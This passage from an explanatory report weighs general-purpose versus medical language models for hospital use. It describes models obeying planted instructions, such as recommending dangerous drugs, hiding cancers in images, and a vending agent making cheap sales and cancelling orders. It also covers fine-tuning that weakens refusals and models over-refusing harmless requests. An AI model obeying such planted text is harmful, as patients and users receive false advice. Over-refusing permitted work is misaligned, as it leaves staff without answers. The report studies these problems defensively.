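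According to the post, an older idea from computer security, the "confused deputy", fits better. A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. OpenAI's office vending-machine agent, Vendy, is a small example. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the company's automated attacker got Vendy to sell an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning one they can't fully repair.

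### What the impossibility argument establishes

Pant and colleagues try to turn this position into a theorem. They define a property called semantic-faithful control, which a model has if its decisions about refusing, using tools, routing requests and writing to memory depend only on what untrusted text means, not on how it is encoded. For example, adding a string of meaningless characters to a request should never turn a refusal into compliance.

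Their argument begins with the difficulty of telling where text came from. Let *TV* be the total variation distance between the model's internal representations of trusted and untrusted text, where 0 means that the two are identical and 1 means that they never overlap. If both kinds are equally common, even the best possible detector has an error rate of

½ × (1 − *TV*)

With *TV* at 0.9, it would be wrong 5% of the time. Untrusted text also reaches the decision-making computation through the second sum above. Finally, an attacker can encode the same content in infinitely many ways, but training can cover only finitely many. The paper concludes that no defence inside such a model can guarantee the property.

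Trusted and untrusted text certainly overlap as raw tokens, but part of the paper's argument assumes that they still overlap deeper in the network, where each representation also reflects its position and context. The paper supports this assumption with measurements on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. This support is weak because the statistic used can be low even for two groups that don't overlap.

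The proof's conclusion that the model fails on an untested encoding is also too strong. The proof shows only that training on other encodings doesn't by itself guarantee correct behaviour there, and a model can behave correctly without that guarantee. When Pant and colleagues tried five kinds of attack on two small models, both models refused every harmful request, although the attacks changed the length and wording of some replies.

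The property doesn't fit prompt injection well. It requires a model's decisions to depend only on meaning, so a model that obeyed every planted command, in any encoding, would satisfy it. It also covers decisions rather than the content of answers, so it doesn't address an ordinary reply that gives the wrong dose.

The practical conclusion is less controversial than the proof. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) takes it as known that prevention is impossible "in the general case", but adds that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. One reader objected that a different architecture might not have the problem.

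The theorem alone does not show that general-purpose language models are unsuitable, because the example hospital needs successful attacks to be rare, not impossible. Pant and colleagues deny that their result makes all defences equally ineffective. They compare the problem to buffer overflows, which arise because ordinary computers keep programs and data in the same memory. Containing those attacks took about three decades of layered defences, and hospitals used such computers throughout that time.

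The argument also gives no reason to prefer a specialised base model. MedGemma processes instructions and documents in one stream, as a general-purpose model does, so the flaw would disqualify both or neither. The designs to which the theorem does not apply differ from these models in structure, not subject matter. One keeps separate internal pathways for instructions and data. Another, an experimental method called ASIDE, represents instruction tokens and data tokens differently from the first layer onwards. A third leaves decisions about tools to ordinary software outside the model, and a hospital can add such software to a general-purpose model today.

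Still, the theorem's point about unlimited phrasings matters more here than for accidental errors, because an attacker will search for the rare phrasing that works.

### Why an agent that only answers questions is still exposed

Most advice about prompt injection is about agents that can act. David C says the worst case for an agent with tools is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to them. An agent that can't place orders, send messages or delete files may therefore look safe.

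With the hospital's agent, however, the harm comes from the answer itself. If a hidden line in a referral letter makes the agent report that a patient has no allergies, the attack has succeeded by the time a nurse reads the screen. Other software has no forbidden action to block, and the reply looks like any other. The clinician has no reason to dispute it either, since the false statement didn't come from them.

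Planted text can also be false information, such as a forged guideline that gives ten times the correct dose. A model trained to ignore orders in documents would still repeat the dose, because it is meant to rely on guidelines. A forgery can fool a pharmacist too, but one who reads the document itself, rather than only the agent's summary, has a chance to notice an unfamiliar publisher or a strange layout.

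The risk from hidden instructions depends on who can write to the agent's sources and what they want. Few people have a reason to make a hospital harm a stranger, but a patient who wants opioids has a reason to alter a letter, and a company selling a supplement has a reason to plant praise for it on the web. If the agent reads only guidelines that the hospital's pharmacists maintain, outsiders can't easily insert instructions.

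### Experiments with medical advice and medical images

The most widely applicable warning for medicine comes from Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (JAMA Network Open). They ran 216 simulated conversations between a patient and a model, half of them with an attack, covering 12 scenarios and three small, cheap models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). In the attacked conversations, software added hidden instructions to the patient's third message. Some promoted a treatment in terms tailored to the patient's case, such as red ginseng for diabetes. Others cited invented meta-analyses or guidelines to justify dangerous drugs.

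In the reply right after the attack, the models recommended the unsafe treatment in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of the 108 conversations without an attack. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini did so in every attacked conversation, and Claude did so in 30 of 36. Two turns later, the unsafe recommendation was still present in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations. However, Claude refused all three times to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient.

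Lee and colleagues then tried the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models of the time, with five attacks on each. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug all five times, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so four times. None of the models recommended it without an attack.

These rates are alarming, but the study assumed an attacker with a lot of access. In the flagship test, malicious code in the patient's browser rewrote the message before it reached the model. An attacker with that much control over the browser could probably change the answer on the screen without involving the model. The planted text also arrived as part of the user's own message, to which models give more authority than to a document. The study is therefore good evidence that these models would give dangerous advice if the right text reached them, but weaker evidence that a sentence buried in one of 20 clinical documents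 would have the same effect. The study concludes that putting such models in front of patients is premature, and points out that patients are less able than professionals to recognise fabricated evidence.

An earlier study came closer to the hospital's situation. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, took images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including scans, photographs of melanomas and microscope slides. They made 594 attacks on four models that can read images. Some put the instruction in the prompt, while others wrote it into the image itself, or into the image before it, sometimes in tiny or faint letters that a person would easily overlook. One version told the model to name the organ but say that it looked healthy. The table shows how often each model failed to report the cancer:

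| Model | No attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Outside clinics often supply images to hospitals, sometimes on a disc, so an attacker could alter one before it arrived, without access to the hospital's systems. Clusmann and colleagues also tried instructing the models to behave ethically and having a second copy of each model check the first one's answer. Neither measure helped three of the models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction cut the share of successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%.

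All four models date from 2024, and even without an attack they missed too many cancers for anyone to rely on them. Developers have since trained current models specifically to resist such attacks, so these results don't show how vulnerable current models are.

### How far attack rates have fallen

The most useful comparisons come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Its benchmark, built with British and American government institutes and several developers, reuses attacks that people devised in public competitions. The attacks are meant to make an agent leak data, destroy files, compromise a system or move money. The usual measure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Developers publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

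In July 2026, Anthropic reported a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies later published results on a larger version of the benchmark:

| Model | Earlier version (1,130 attacks) | Larger version (about 1,800 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
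| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – |

The results for the larger version come from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from September. OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic left out its protections against prompt injection. Both companies have since released newer models.

Each company's newer model does much better than its predecessor, and other tests show the same trend. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, attackers allowed up to 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of tests in which the model operated a computer through its screen. In Anthropic's July test of the same kind, also with 200 attempts, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in one of 14 scenarios.

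However, these figures vary with the version of the benchmark and the model's settings. Opus 5's rate more than doubled between the two versions, and Sol's rose by a third. In Anthropic's September tests of computer use, 0.18% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded when it could reason before acting, and 3.57% when it couldn't. A hospital that switched off reasoning to get faster answers could therefore make attacks on its agent about 20 times as likely to succeed.

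Even the ranking of models depends on the test. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Sol is the most robust of the three GPT-5.6 models and Luna the least. On OpenAI's own tests of instructions hidden in outside content, TechRepublic reports the reverse, with attacks succeeding 3.77% of the time against Sol and 2.94% against Luna. The most capable model isn't always the safest either. In Anthropic's July tests of agents using a web browser, attacks on the model alone worked 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against the smaller Sonnet 5. (Opus 5's much-reported rate of zero in that test depended on safeguards outside the model, and without them it was 3.7%.)

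None of these tests measures how often planted text changes medical advice. A model that refuses a plainly wrong instruction, such as sending its user's files to a stranger, may still accept a false dose that doesn't look suspicious.

### What persistence gains an attacker

A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time in the July results. If every attempt had the same chance, independent of the others, the probability of at least one success in 15 would be

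1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁵ ≈ 0.38

The measured rate was 20.0%, about half of that, so the attempts can't be independent with equal chances of success. This is probably because the scenarios differ in difficulty. The published figure is an average over all of them, and once attempts have succeeded on the easy ones, further attempts add little.

A hypothetical split would fit both numbers. Suppose Sol were immune in 78% of scenarios and 14% of attempts succeeded in the other 22%. Across all scenarios, a single attempt would then succeed 3.1% of the time on average, and at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 20% of the time. In the weak scenarios alone, that second figure would be about 90%. Real scenarios surely don't fall into two neat groups, but the example shows how a modest average can hide a serious weakness. If the hospital's own scenario is one of the weak ones, its risk is much higher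 than the average.

Results for an older model show the same pattern over more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates for ten and 100 would have been 38% and 99%. Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker less than the simple formula predicts, but they still helped a lot here, and the rate kept rising after the tenth attempt.

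The formula also assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, but an attacker who finds wording that works can use it again. Anthropic points out that the same malicious email, sent to a thousand inboxes, can compromise every agent that summarises it. In a hospital, one altered guideline could affect the answer to every question on its subject until someone noticed.

Repeated attempts raise the risk of being caught, and outsiders usually don't know how a particular agent works, but an attacker can practise on the underlying model first. Saint-Luc's assistant runs on a model that anyone can download, so an attacker could try thousands of phrasings on a private copy without the hospital noticing. A rented model is harder to practise on in secret, though anyone can open an account with the same supplier.

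### Training a model to resist

Developers can train a model on prompts that contain planted instructions and reward it for carrying out the original task instead. OpenAI automates much of this training. According to TechRepublic, the company trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, by rewarding it for getting other models to disobey higher-priority instructions, then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One attack technique that worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 worked less than 10% of the time against Sol.

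OpenAI continued this training with GPT-6 Astra. On its internal test, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an eighteenfold reduction. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the reduction from Sol to Astra was only about threefold. The two tests count success differently, which may account for part of the gap. But the internal test also uses attacks from GPT-Red, which helped to train the model, and a model can be expected to do better against attacks from a system used in its training.

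Outside benchmarks can also make a model look more secure than it is. Gray Swan's benchmark consists of attacks that people wrote against particular models in competitions and that also worked on others. The models targeted in the competitions tend to score worse, because some of the attacks were written for them, so Anthropic now leaves those models out of its comparison. This makes the comparison fairer, but the published rates then cover only attacks written for other models, and don't show how well a model would resist attacks designed for it. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can create "a false sense of security".

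Its September results show how much the success rate can depend on the attacker. An automated attacker from Gray Swan had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, and 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Against the same model in the same scenarios, 90.93% of its attempts succeeded, with at least one success in every scenario. Against Sonnet 5, 19.47% of its attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

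Anthropic regards this as a stress test rather than a forecast, because the attacker had practised on the scenarios used in the test. This caution is reasonable, and few people who might attack a hospital have comparable resources. But both tests used the same model, so its low rate against the first attacker depended largely on that attacker's limits.

Fable 5.1's results are harder to interpret. The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts, but Fable did not answer every request. When one of Anthropic's filters flags a request as a possible cybersecurity risk, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable answered itself. This may mean that Fable is much more robust, or that the filter sent the most dangerous requests to Opus and left Fable with the easier ones. For a hospital that rents Fable, the combined rate of 56.87% is more relevant,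 because the hospital would get both models.

The example hospital can turn these rates around and ask how many of its 100,000 questions a year could involve planted text before it reached its limit of ten wrong answers. The table assumes that the agent makes no other mistakes, and that planted text changes an answer as often as it triggered a harmful action in the tests:

| Test result | Success per attempt | Questions with planted text that would produce ten wrong answers |
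|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| Opus 5, larger Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 2,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 323 |
| Opus 5, stronger attacker in coding tests | 90.9% | 11 |

With Opus 5, the answer is 2,500 questions or 11, depending on who is attacking. Nobody is likely to plant text in enough patient letters to affect 2,500 questions, but an agent could easily read a single altered page in a popular guideline 11 times in a week. The hospital can't choose its attackers or work out from any developer's attack rate which figure to plan for, but it has some control over who can add to the documents its agent reads.

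## What fine-tuning and supplier updates do to a base model's safety

The attack rates in system cards, like most published safety results, describe a model as its developer released it. These results may no longer apply if a hospital trains the model further, or if its supplier replaces the model behind a rented service.

### Why harmless training data can weaken refusals

The concern goes back to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023), which showed that a small amount of harmful material in the fine-tuning data could make a model much less safe. Fine-tuning on harmless data alone also made models refuse fewer harmful requests. The second result matters more to a hospital, which is unlikely to deliberately train a model on harmful material.

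One likely reason is that specialist training data rarely contains refusals. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on 10,000 medical exam questions, the right response in every example is to answer. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, saw a similar effect even with data meant to make models safer, most of which was helpful answers rather than refusals. After training on 10,000 replies from this data, Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with 2.6 billion parameters, failed to refuse 24.5% of harmful requests, up from 1.5%.

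Refusal training also seems shallow. Paramkusham cites a later paper by Qi and co-authors, which found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. A model that starts with "I'm sorry" will usually go on to refuse. Fine-tuning that changes how replies begin, such as teaching the model to start with the letter of a multiple-choice option, could therefore remove much of the protection.

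Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, examined a medical version of Llama-2, a 2023 model from Meta. They computed a "refusal direction" by averaging the model's internal activity on harmful prompts and subtracting the average on harmless ones. At the layer they studied, harmful prompts produced about a quarter less activity along this direction in the medical version than in the original. Almost none of this loss came from changes to that layer's own weights, so earlier layers must have passed on a weaker signal. In this one model, medical training seems to have left the refusal mechanism largely intact but weakened the signal that triggers it.

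### Medical models compared with their originals

Comparing a medical model with the exact model it came from avoids the differences in age and size that made earlier comparisons with general-purpose models hard to interpret. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) made two such comparisons in *JMedEthicBench*. They started from 67 ethical guidelines of the Japan Medical Association and had language models write requests that would break them. They kept 1,935 that at least two of five other models refused. Language models then spread each request over several turns, typically opening with an innocent academic question and moving towards the harmful one through fiction or history. The final test had 2,345 conversations of three turns each, and two models scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

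| Size | Qwen3 | II-Medical (Qwen3 after medical fine-tuning) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 5.60 | 4.50 | −1.10 |
| 32 billion parameters | 6.40 | 4.85 | −1.55 |

The smaller Qwen3, a quarter the size of the larger one, scored 0.80 points lower. Medical training lowered the score by more than that at both sizes, so the larger medical model scored below the smaller original. Language doesn't explain the medical models' weakness, since all six in the study did even worse in English.

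However, both pairs come from one developer and may reflect a single training recipe. Qwen3 was also far from safe before fine-tuning. Claude Opus 4.1 stayed above 9 on every turn, so the choice of base model mattered more than fine-tuning, at least for a hospital that is free to rent its model.

A study with more pairs of models found no consistent effect. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. The models controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room and received 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication. Seven of the medical models broke medical ethics less often than their counterparts. On average, the medical models' rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that chance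 could easily produce (p = 0.451).

The average hides differences between developers. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their originals, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe than Gemma at 4 billion parameters and safer at 27 billion. Many of the pairs were based on Llama models, all of which complied with more than 60% of the harmful instructions, so some of the originals had little room to become less safe.

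The two studies are compatible if the effect depends on how a developer does the training. One property can also improve while another declines. MedGemma-27B, for instance, deferred to mistaken patients much less than Gemma did. A hospital therefore can't assume that a medical model has kept or lost the safety of its base model, so it has to test the version it plans to use.

### Small models in healthcare, law and finance

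Paramkusham extended the question to law and finance, using three models small enough to train on a consumer graphics card. The study measured two things. One was how often a model failed to refuse 200 harmful requests, put to it directly without any tricks. The other was its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model prefers true answers to popular misconceptions. The table gives averages over three training runs on unaltered specialist data:

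| | Before | After healthcare | After law | After finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, harmful requests not refused | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, harmful requests not refused | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| Gemma-2 2B, TruthfulQA score | 0.531 | 0.462 | 0.523 | 0.475 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, TruthfulQA score | 0.434 | 0.408 | 0.456 | 0.456 |

The third model, TinyLlama, refused none of the requests even before fine-tuning. In the other two, healthcare training worsened both measures the most, while training on law or finance made Llama slightly more truthful. Most of the changes were modest. Adding misleading statements and contradictions to the training data made no consistent difference.

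The first version of the paper reported that Llama failed to refuse 70% of requests after legal training. The scoring program looked for phrases such as "I can't" typed with a straight apostrophe, but the retrained model often used a curly one, so the program missed those refusals. When Paramkusham corrected this, the figure fell to 10%. Reports that fine-tuning has destroyed a model's safety are therefore worth checking for how the researchers counted refusals.

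None of these tests measured whether a model still says "I don't know" when it should. For an agent that only hospital staff can use, that matters more than refusing unethical requests, because few pharmacists will make them. Training only on questions with answers could plausibly weaken abstention in the same way, but the evidence here doesn't show this.

### Preserving or restoring safety

A builder can try to protect a model's safety during fine-tuning. Paramkusham tested three ways of doing so, and none made Gemma or Llama refuse more harmful requests on average:

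- Training on pairs of better and worse replies after the specialist training changed almost nothing, because the model barely learned to tell the pairs apart.
- Mixing general safety examples into the specialist data raised the share of requests not refused by 9.6 percentage points on average, and by almost 45 points for Gemma in healthcare.
- Merging the specialist model's changes with those from separate safety training had little effect on refusals, but lowered Gemma's TruthfulQA score by a further 0.04.

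The second method was also inconsistent. Three training runs on the same finance data, differing only in their random starting point, produced versions of Gemma that failed to refuse 2%, 15% and 69.5% of harmful requests. A builder who trained once and got the 2% result would not have known that another run could reach 69.5%. Paramkusham suspects that the cause is the safety data, which contains many helpful answers, and thinks examples of refusals might work better.

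Chhabra and colleagues repair a model after fine-tuning, without training it again. Their method, SPECTRA, takes the refusal direction *r* from the original model and adds it to some of the fine-tuned model's weights:

*W*′ = *W* + *α* *r* *r*ᵀ *W̃*

Here *W* is a table of weights in the fine-tuned model, *W̃* is the part of it most active on harmful prompts, and *α* sets the strength of the change. A layer's output *h* becomes *h* + *βr*, where *β* depends on how much *h* resembles the model's usual output on harmful prompts. *β* should be large for a harmful request, pushing the model towards refusing, and near zero for an ordinary question, leaving the answer alone.

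| Fine-tuned model | Harmful requests in its own field that succeeded, before | After SPECTRA | Change in wrongly refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, medicine | 28.8% | 11.6% | +0.2 points |
| Llama-2 7B, law | 17.0% | 6.5% | −0.8 points |
| Llama-2 7B, finance | 8.5% | 7.1% | +0.1 points |
| Gemma-2 9B, medicine | 20.0% | 5.4% | +0.3 points |
| Gemma-2 9B, finance | 71.8% | 7.0% | +1.3 points |

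SPECTRA has small side effects, which is a real advance over an older way of adding a refusal direction that raised wrongful refusals by 94 points on average, enough to make a model useless. But the repair was incomplete, and one automated attack still succeeded 43% of the time against the legal model and 47% against the Llama finance model. The Gemma finance model, which improved most, lost 5 points on a general reading test. Chhabra and colleagues adjusted the settings separately for each model, and a builder would have to do the same. The method also requires access to the weights, so a hospital could not use it on a model it rents.

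Another approach trains a model to follow a written policy. In *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a model reads the policy before replying, and a second copy learns to reply in the same way without seeing it. For Qwen2.5-14B, the average rate of unsafe replies fell from 23.9% to 3.0%. The share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered also fell, from 96.4% to 90.4%. These results are for general-purpose models, so they don't show that the method restores safety that specialist training has removed. Refusing such harmless requests is also a problem in a hospital, where someone asking about the lethal dose of a drug may be treating an overdose.

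Prompt instructions alone did little to make the least safe models safer. Nakao and Takemoto added reminders to behave responsibly to the prompts of 17 models that had complied with over 80% of harmful instructions. Their average compliance rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminders, MedGemma-4B refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%. A hospital that tested the reminders only on harmful requests might have missed this increase.

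### When the supplier changes the model

Even if a builder never fine-tunes a model, the supplier can change it through an update. The law firm Hall Render points out in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) that a third-party model may determine when a medical product refuses, how it formats its output and which version is running. The product's maker may also know little about how the supplier trained and tested the model.

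Refusal rates can rise or fall from one version of a model to the next. Nakao and Takemoto rewrote harmful instructions as harmless ones and measured how often models refused the harmless versions. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.9%, both more than the other Claude models. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46.3%, far more than later Gemini models. An update might therefore make the hospital pharmacists' agent refuse to discuss overdoses, or make it discuss them with anyone who asks.

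Even small changes in format can disable a safeguard. Suppose the hospital's software finds the line beginning "Dose:" in each answer and compares the number with a safe maximum. If a new version of the model writes "Recommended dose:" instead, the software may find nothing to check and let the answer through. A switch from straight to curly apostrophes, like the one that caused errors in Paramkusham's scoring program, could make software that monitors refusals miss most of them.

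An update can also change which answers are wrong without changing how many. Suppose a new version corrects 1,000 of the example hospital's 10,000 wrong answers a year but gets wrong 1,000 that the old version got right. Accuracy stays at 90%, but the agent now makes mistakes on questions that staff may have learned to trust it with. The hospital would see no difference if it compared only overall scores, so it needs to compare the two versions answer by answer.

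The supplier can also change which model answers a request without changing the models themselves. Anthropic already passes some requests for Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8, and adjusting the filter that selects those requests would change the share of a hospital's answers that come from each model.

### Pinning a version, retesting, or holding the weights

With version pinning, a builder asks the supplier for a particular dated version of a model instead of the latest one. Nakao and Takemoto, for example, used the version of GPT-4.1 dated 14 April 2025. Pinning keeps earlier test results relevant and lets the builder decide when to switch, until the supplier withdraws the version. But a pinned model doesn't improve. In the robot study, newer models generally complied with fewer harmful instructions. Newer models have also become better at resisting planted instructions. Pinning the model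 may leave the supplier free to change the filters around it, so a contract should cover both the model and the filters.

Regular retesting can catch unannounced changes. Innolitics, a consultancy that builds and tests medical AI for clients, suggested in 2024 that makers could repeat a performance test every night (Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). At the example hospital, which receives about 274 questions a day, a nightly test would limit how many questions a faulty update could affect before someone noticed.

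Such a test finds large changes more easily than small ones. If an update spoiled one answer in 1,000, the hospital would release up to 100 more wrong answers a year, ten times its limit. The chance that a test of 500 randomly chosen questions would contain none of the affected ones is

(1 − 0.001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

Repeating the same 500 questions every night wouldn't improve those odds. Before switching versions, the hospital could instead run the new one on real questions without showing staff its answers. A month would yield about 8,200 comparisons, and pharmacists could focus on the cases where the two versions disagreed. They would still miss errors that both versions made.

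Holding the weights gives a builder the most control. A hospital can freeze the version, as Saint-Luc can, and can fine-tune the model, inspect it or apply a repair such as SPECTRA. But the hospital must then find faults itself and decide when the model is outdated. Models with downloadable weights may also be less safe. In the robot study, the median one complied with 72.8% of harmful instructions, compared with 23.7% for models available only from their makers. Larger and newer downloadable models did better, so the gap should be smaller for a hospital that can afford to run one.

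An unannounced change to the model is probably the worst of these risks for an agent whose answers reach staff unchecked, because it invalidates every earlier test. This is a reason to use a pinned or downloaded model, provided the hospital also sets a date to consider replacing it.

### Many agents on one base

Two agents built on the same base model are likely to share some errors, because both inherit whatever the model failed to learn or learned incorrectly. Suppose a hospital uses a second agent to catch the first one's mistakes. Each is wrong on 10% of questions, and the first gets 10,000 wrong each year. The second would also be wrong on 1,000 of those if their errors were independent, but on 7,000 if, for illustration, 70% of their errors coincided.

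The same problem arises between hospitals. If ten hospitals use different base models, a patient who transfers may benefit when the second hospital's agent disagrees with the first's. If all ten rent the same model, an update that makes it get one drug's dose wrong could affect them all on the same day, and a second opinion from another hospital's agent would seem to confirm the error. The average number of wrong answers might not rise, but they would occur together and be harder to notice.

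A shared base also makes it easier for attackers to reuse their wording, and using different base models gives only partial protection. Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to develop seven strategies for wearing down a model's refusals, and they worked on a wide range of the 22 models tested.

Two agents that share a base should still fail on partly different questions if their documents and software differ, since the choice of search method alone changed how often GPT-5 made unsupported claims about European law. Agents with different bases can also fail together if they read the same outdated guideline. One advantage of a shared base is that a fault reported by one hospital can lead to a correction for all of them, if the supplier acts on the report.

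### How the FDA is approaching the problem

*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a US FDA discussion paper of 18 August 2026, addresses these issues. The agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It changes no policy and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what it discusses. It applies only to software that counts as a medical device, so it would not cover a hospital agent that meets the exemption for decision support.

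The paper considers a "competency-based" approach, modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. A manufacturer would first run standard tests of safety, clinical skill and the ability to cope with varied conditions. It would then confirm the results with real patient data or in realistic use. According to Innolitics, the proposed tests cover several weaknesses discussed here, including prompt injection, false confidence and gradual drift over a long conversation. Refusing too much would also count as a failure.

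The manufacturer would test the finished product, "not the foundation model standing alone", according to a passage quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The FDA uses "foundation model" to mean a general-purpose model that others build on. The law firm WSGR infers that a base model's own test results are unlikely to establish that a product is competent, since prompts, retrieval and safeguards all affect the product's performance. The evidence on fine-tuning supports that view. WSGR also notes that the FDA asks whether to judge some products against the care patients would otherwise get, including no care at all. The fourth premise of the argument against general-purpose models requires this comparison.

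The paper asks how manufacturers should detect and assess a supplier's updates. The possible controls range from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One existing tool is a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes in advance and can then make them without a new application. Such plans suit changes the manufacturer controls better than changes a supplier chooses, which Hall Render observes may be hard to specify beforehand. Manufacturers could instead retest after each change and compare the results with those from the original tests.

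The FDA also suggests voluntary "device master files" for foundation models. A model's developer would give the agency confidential information about its training data, known failures, safeguards and commitments to announce updates. With the developer's permission, product makers could refer to the file in their own applications without seeing its contents. A file would not mean that the model was approved for any medical use, and each maker would still have to show that its own product was safe. The scheme could save makers that use the same model from duplicating work, and help the FDA identify weaknesses their products share. But it depends on developers taking part, and the paper acknowledges that they have little incentive to disclose this information.

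There is more disagreement about whether the FDA should accept greater uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics supports this trade, which would benefit its clients. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA would make it, because the agency has suggested similar trades before and been reluctant to make them. For the hospital, monitoring works best on common errors. A fault that affects one answer in 10,000 could harm several patients before anyone recognised a pattern.

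The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Formal rules may be far off. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to key guidance only years later, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress could act first. A Senate discussion draft would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* reports.

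### What EU law requires of suppliers

The European Union has gone further and put suppliers' duties into law. Its AI Act of 2024 places most of the responsibility for a "high-risk" system on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A hospital can be a provider if it builds its own agent or, under Article 25(1), if it gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose.

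"High-risk" is narrower than "high-stakes" as used here. It covers AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an independent assessment before sale. It also covers listed uses such as emergency triage, credit scoring and assistance to judges. An ordinary law firm's research tool is not on the list, even if a client could lose a lot because of a wrong answer.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout each system's life and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider and each component supplier, setting out the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date and give it to companies that build on those models. The FDA's master files, by contrast, would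 be voluntary and keep the information from the product's maker.

Neither provision obliges a supplier to keep an old version running. If an update was not foreseen in a system's original assessment and affects the system's compliance, it is a "substantial modification" under the Act, and Article 43(4) requires a new assessment. The provider is responsible for that assessment even if the supplier made the change, so it has good reason to insist on version pinning and advance notice in the written agreement.

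These rules are hard to apply to downloaded models. Article 53 exempts developers of open-source models from the documentation duty unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 25(4) also exempts open-source components, but explicitly not general-purpose models. It is unclear how a hospital would get a written agreement from the developer of a model it had downloaded.

The version of the Act adopted in 2024 applied the high-risk rules to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Providers should therefore check the current consolidated text for their deadlines.

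## Whether safeguards around the model can make up for its weaknesses

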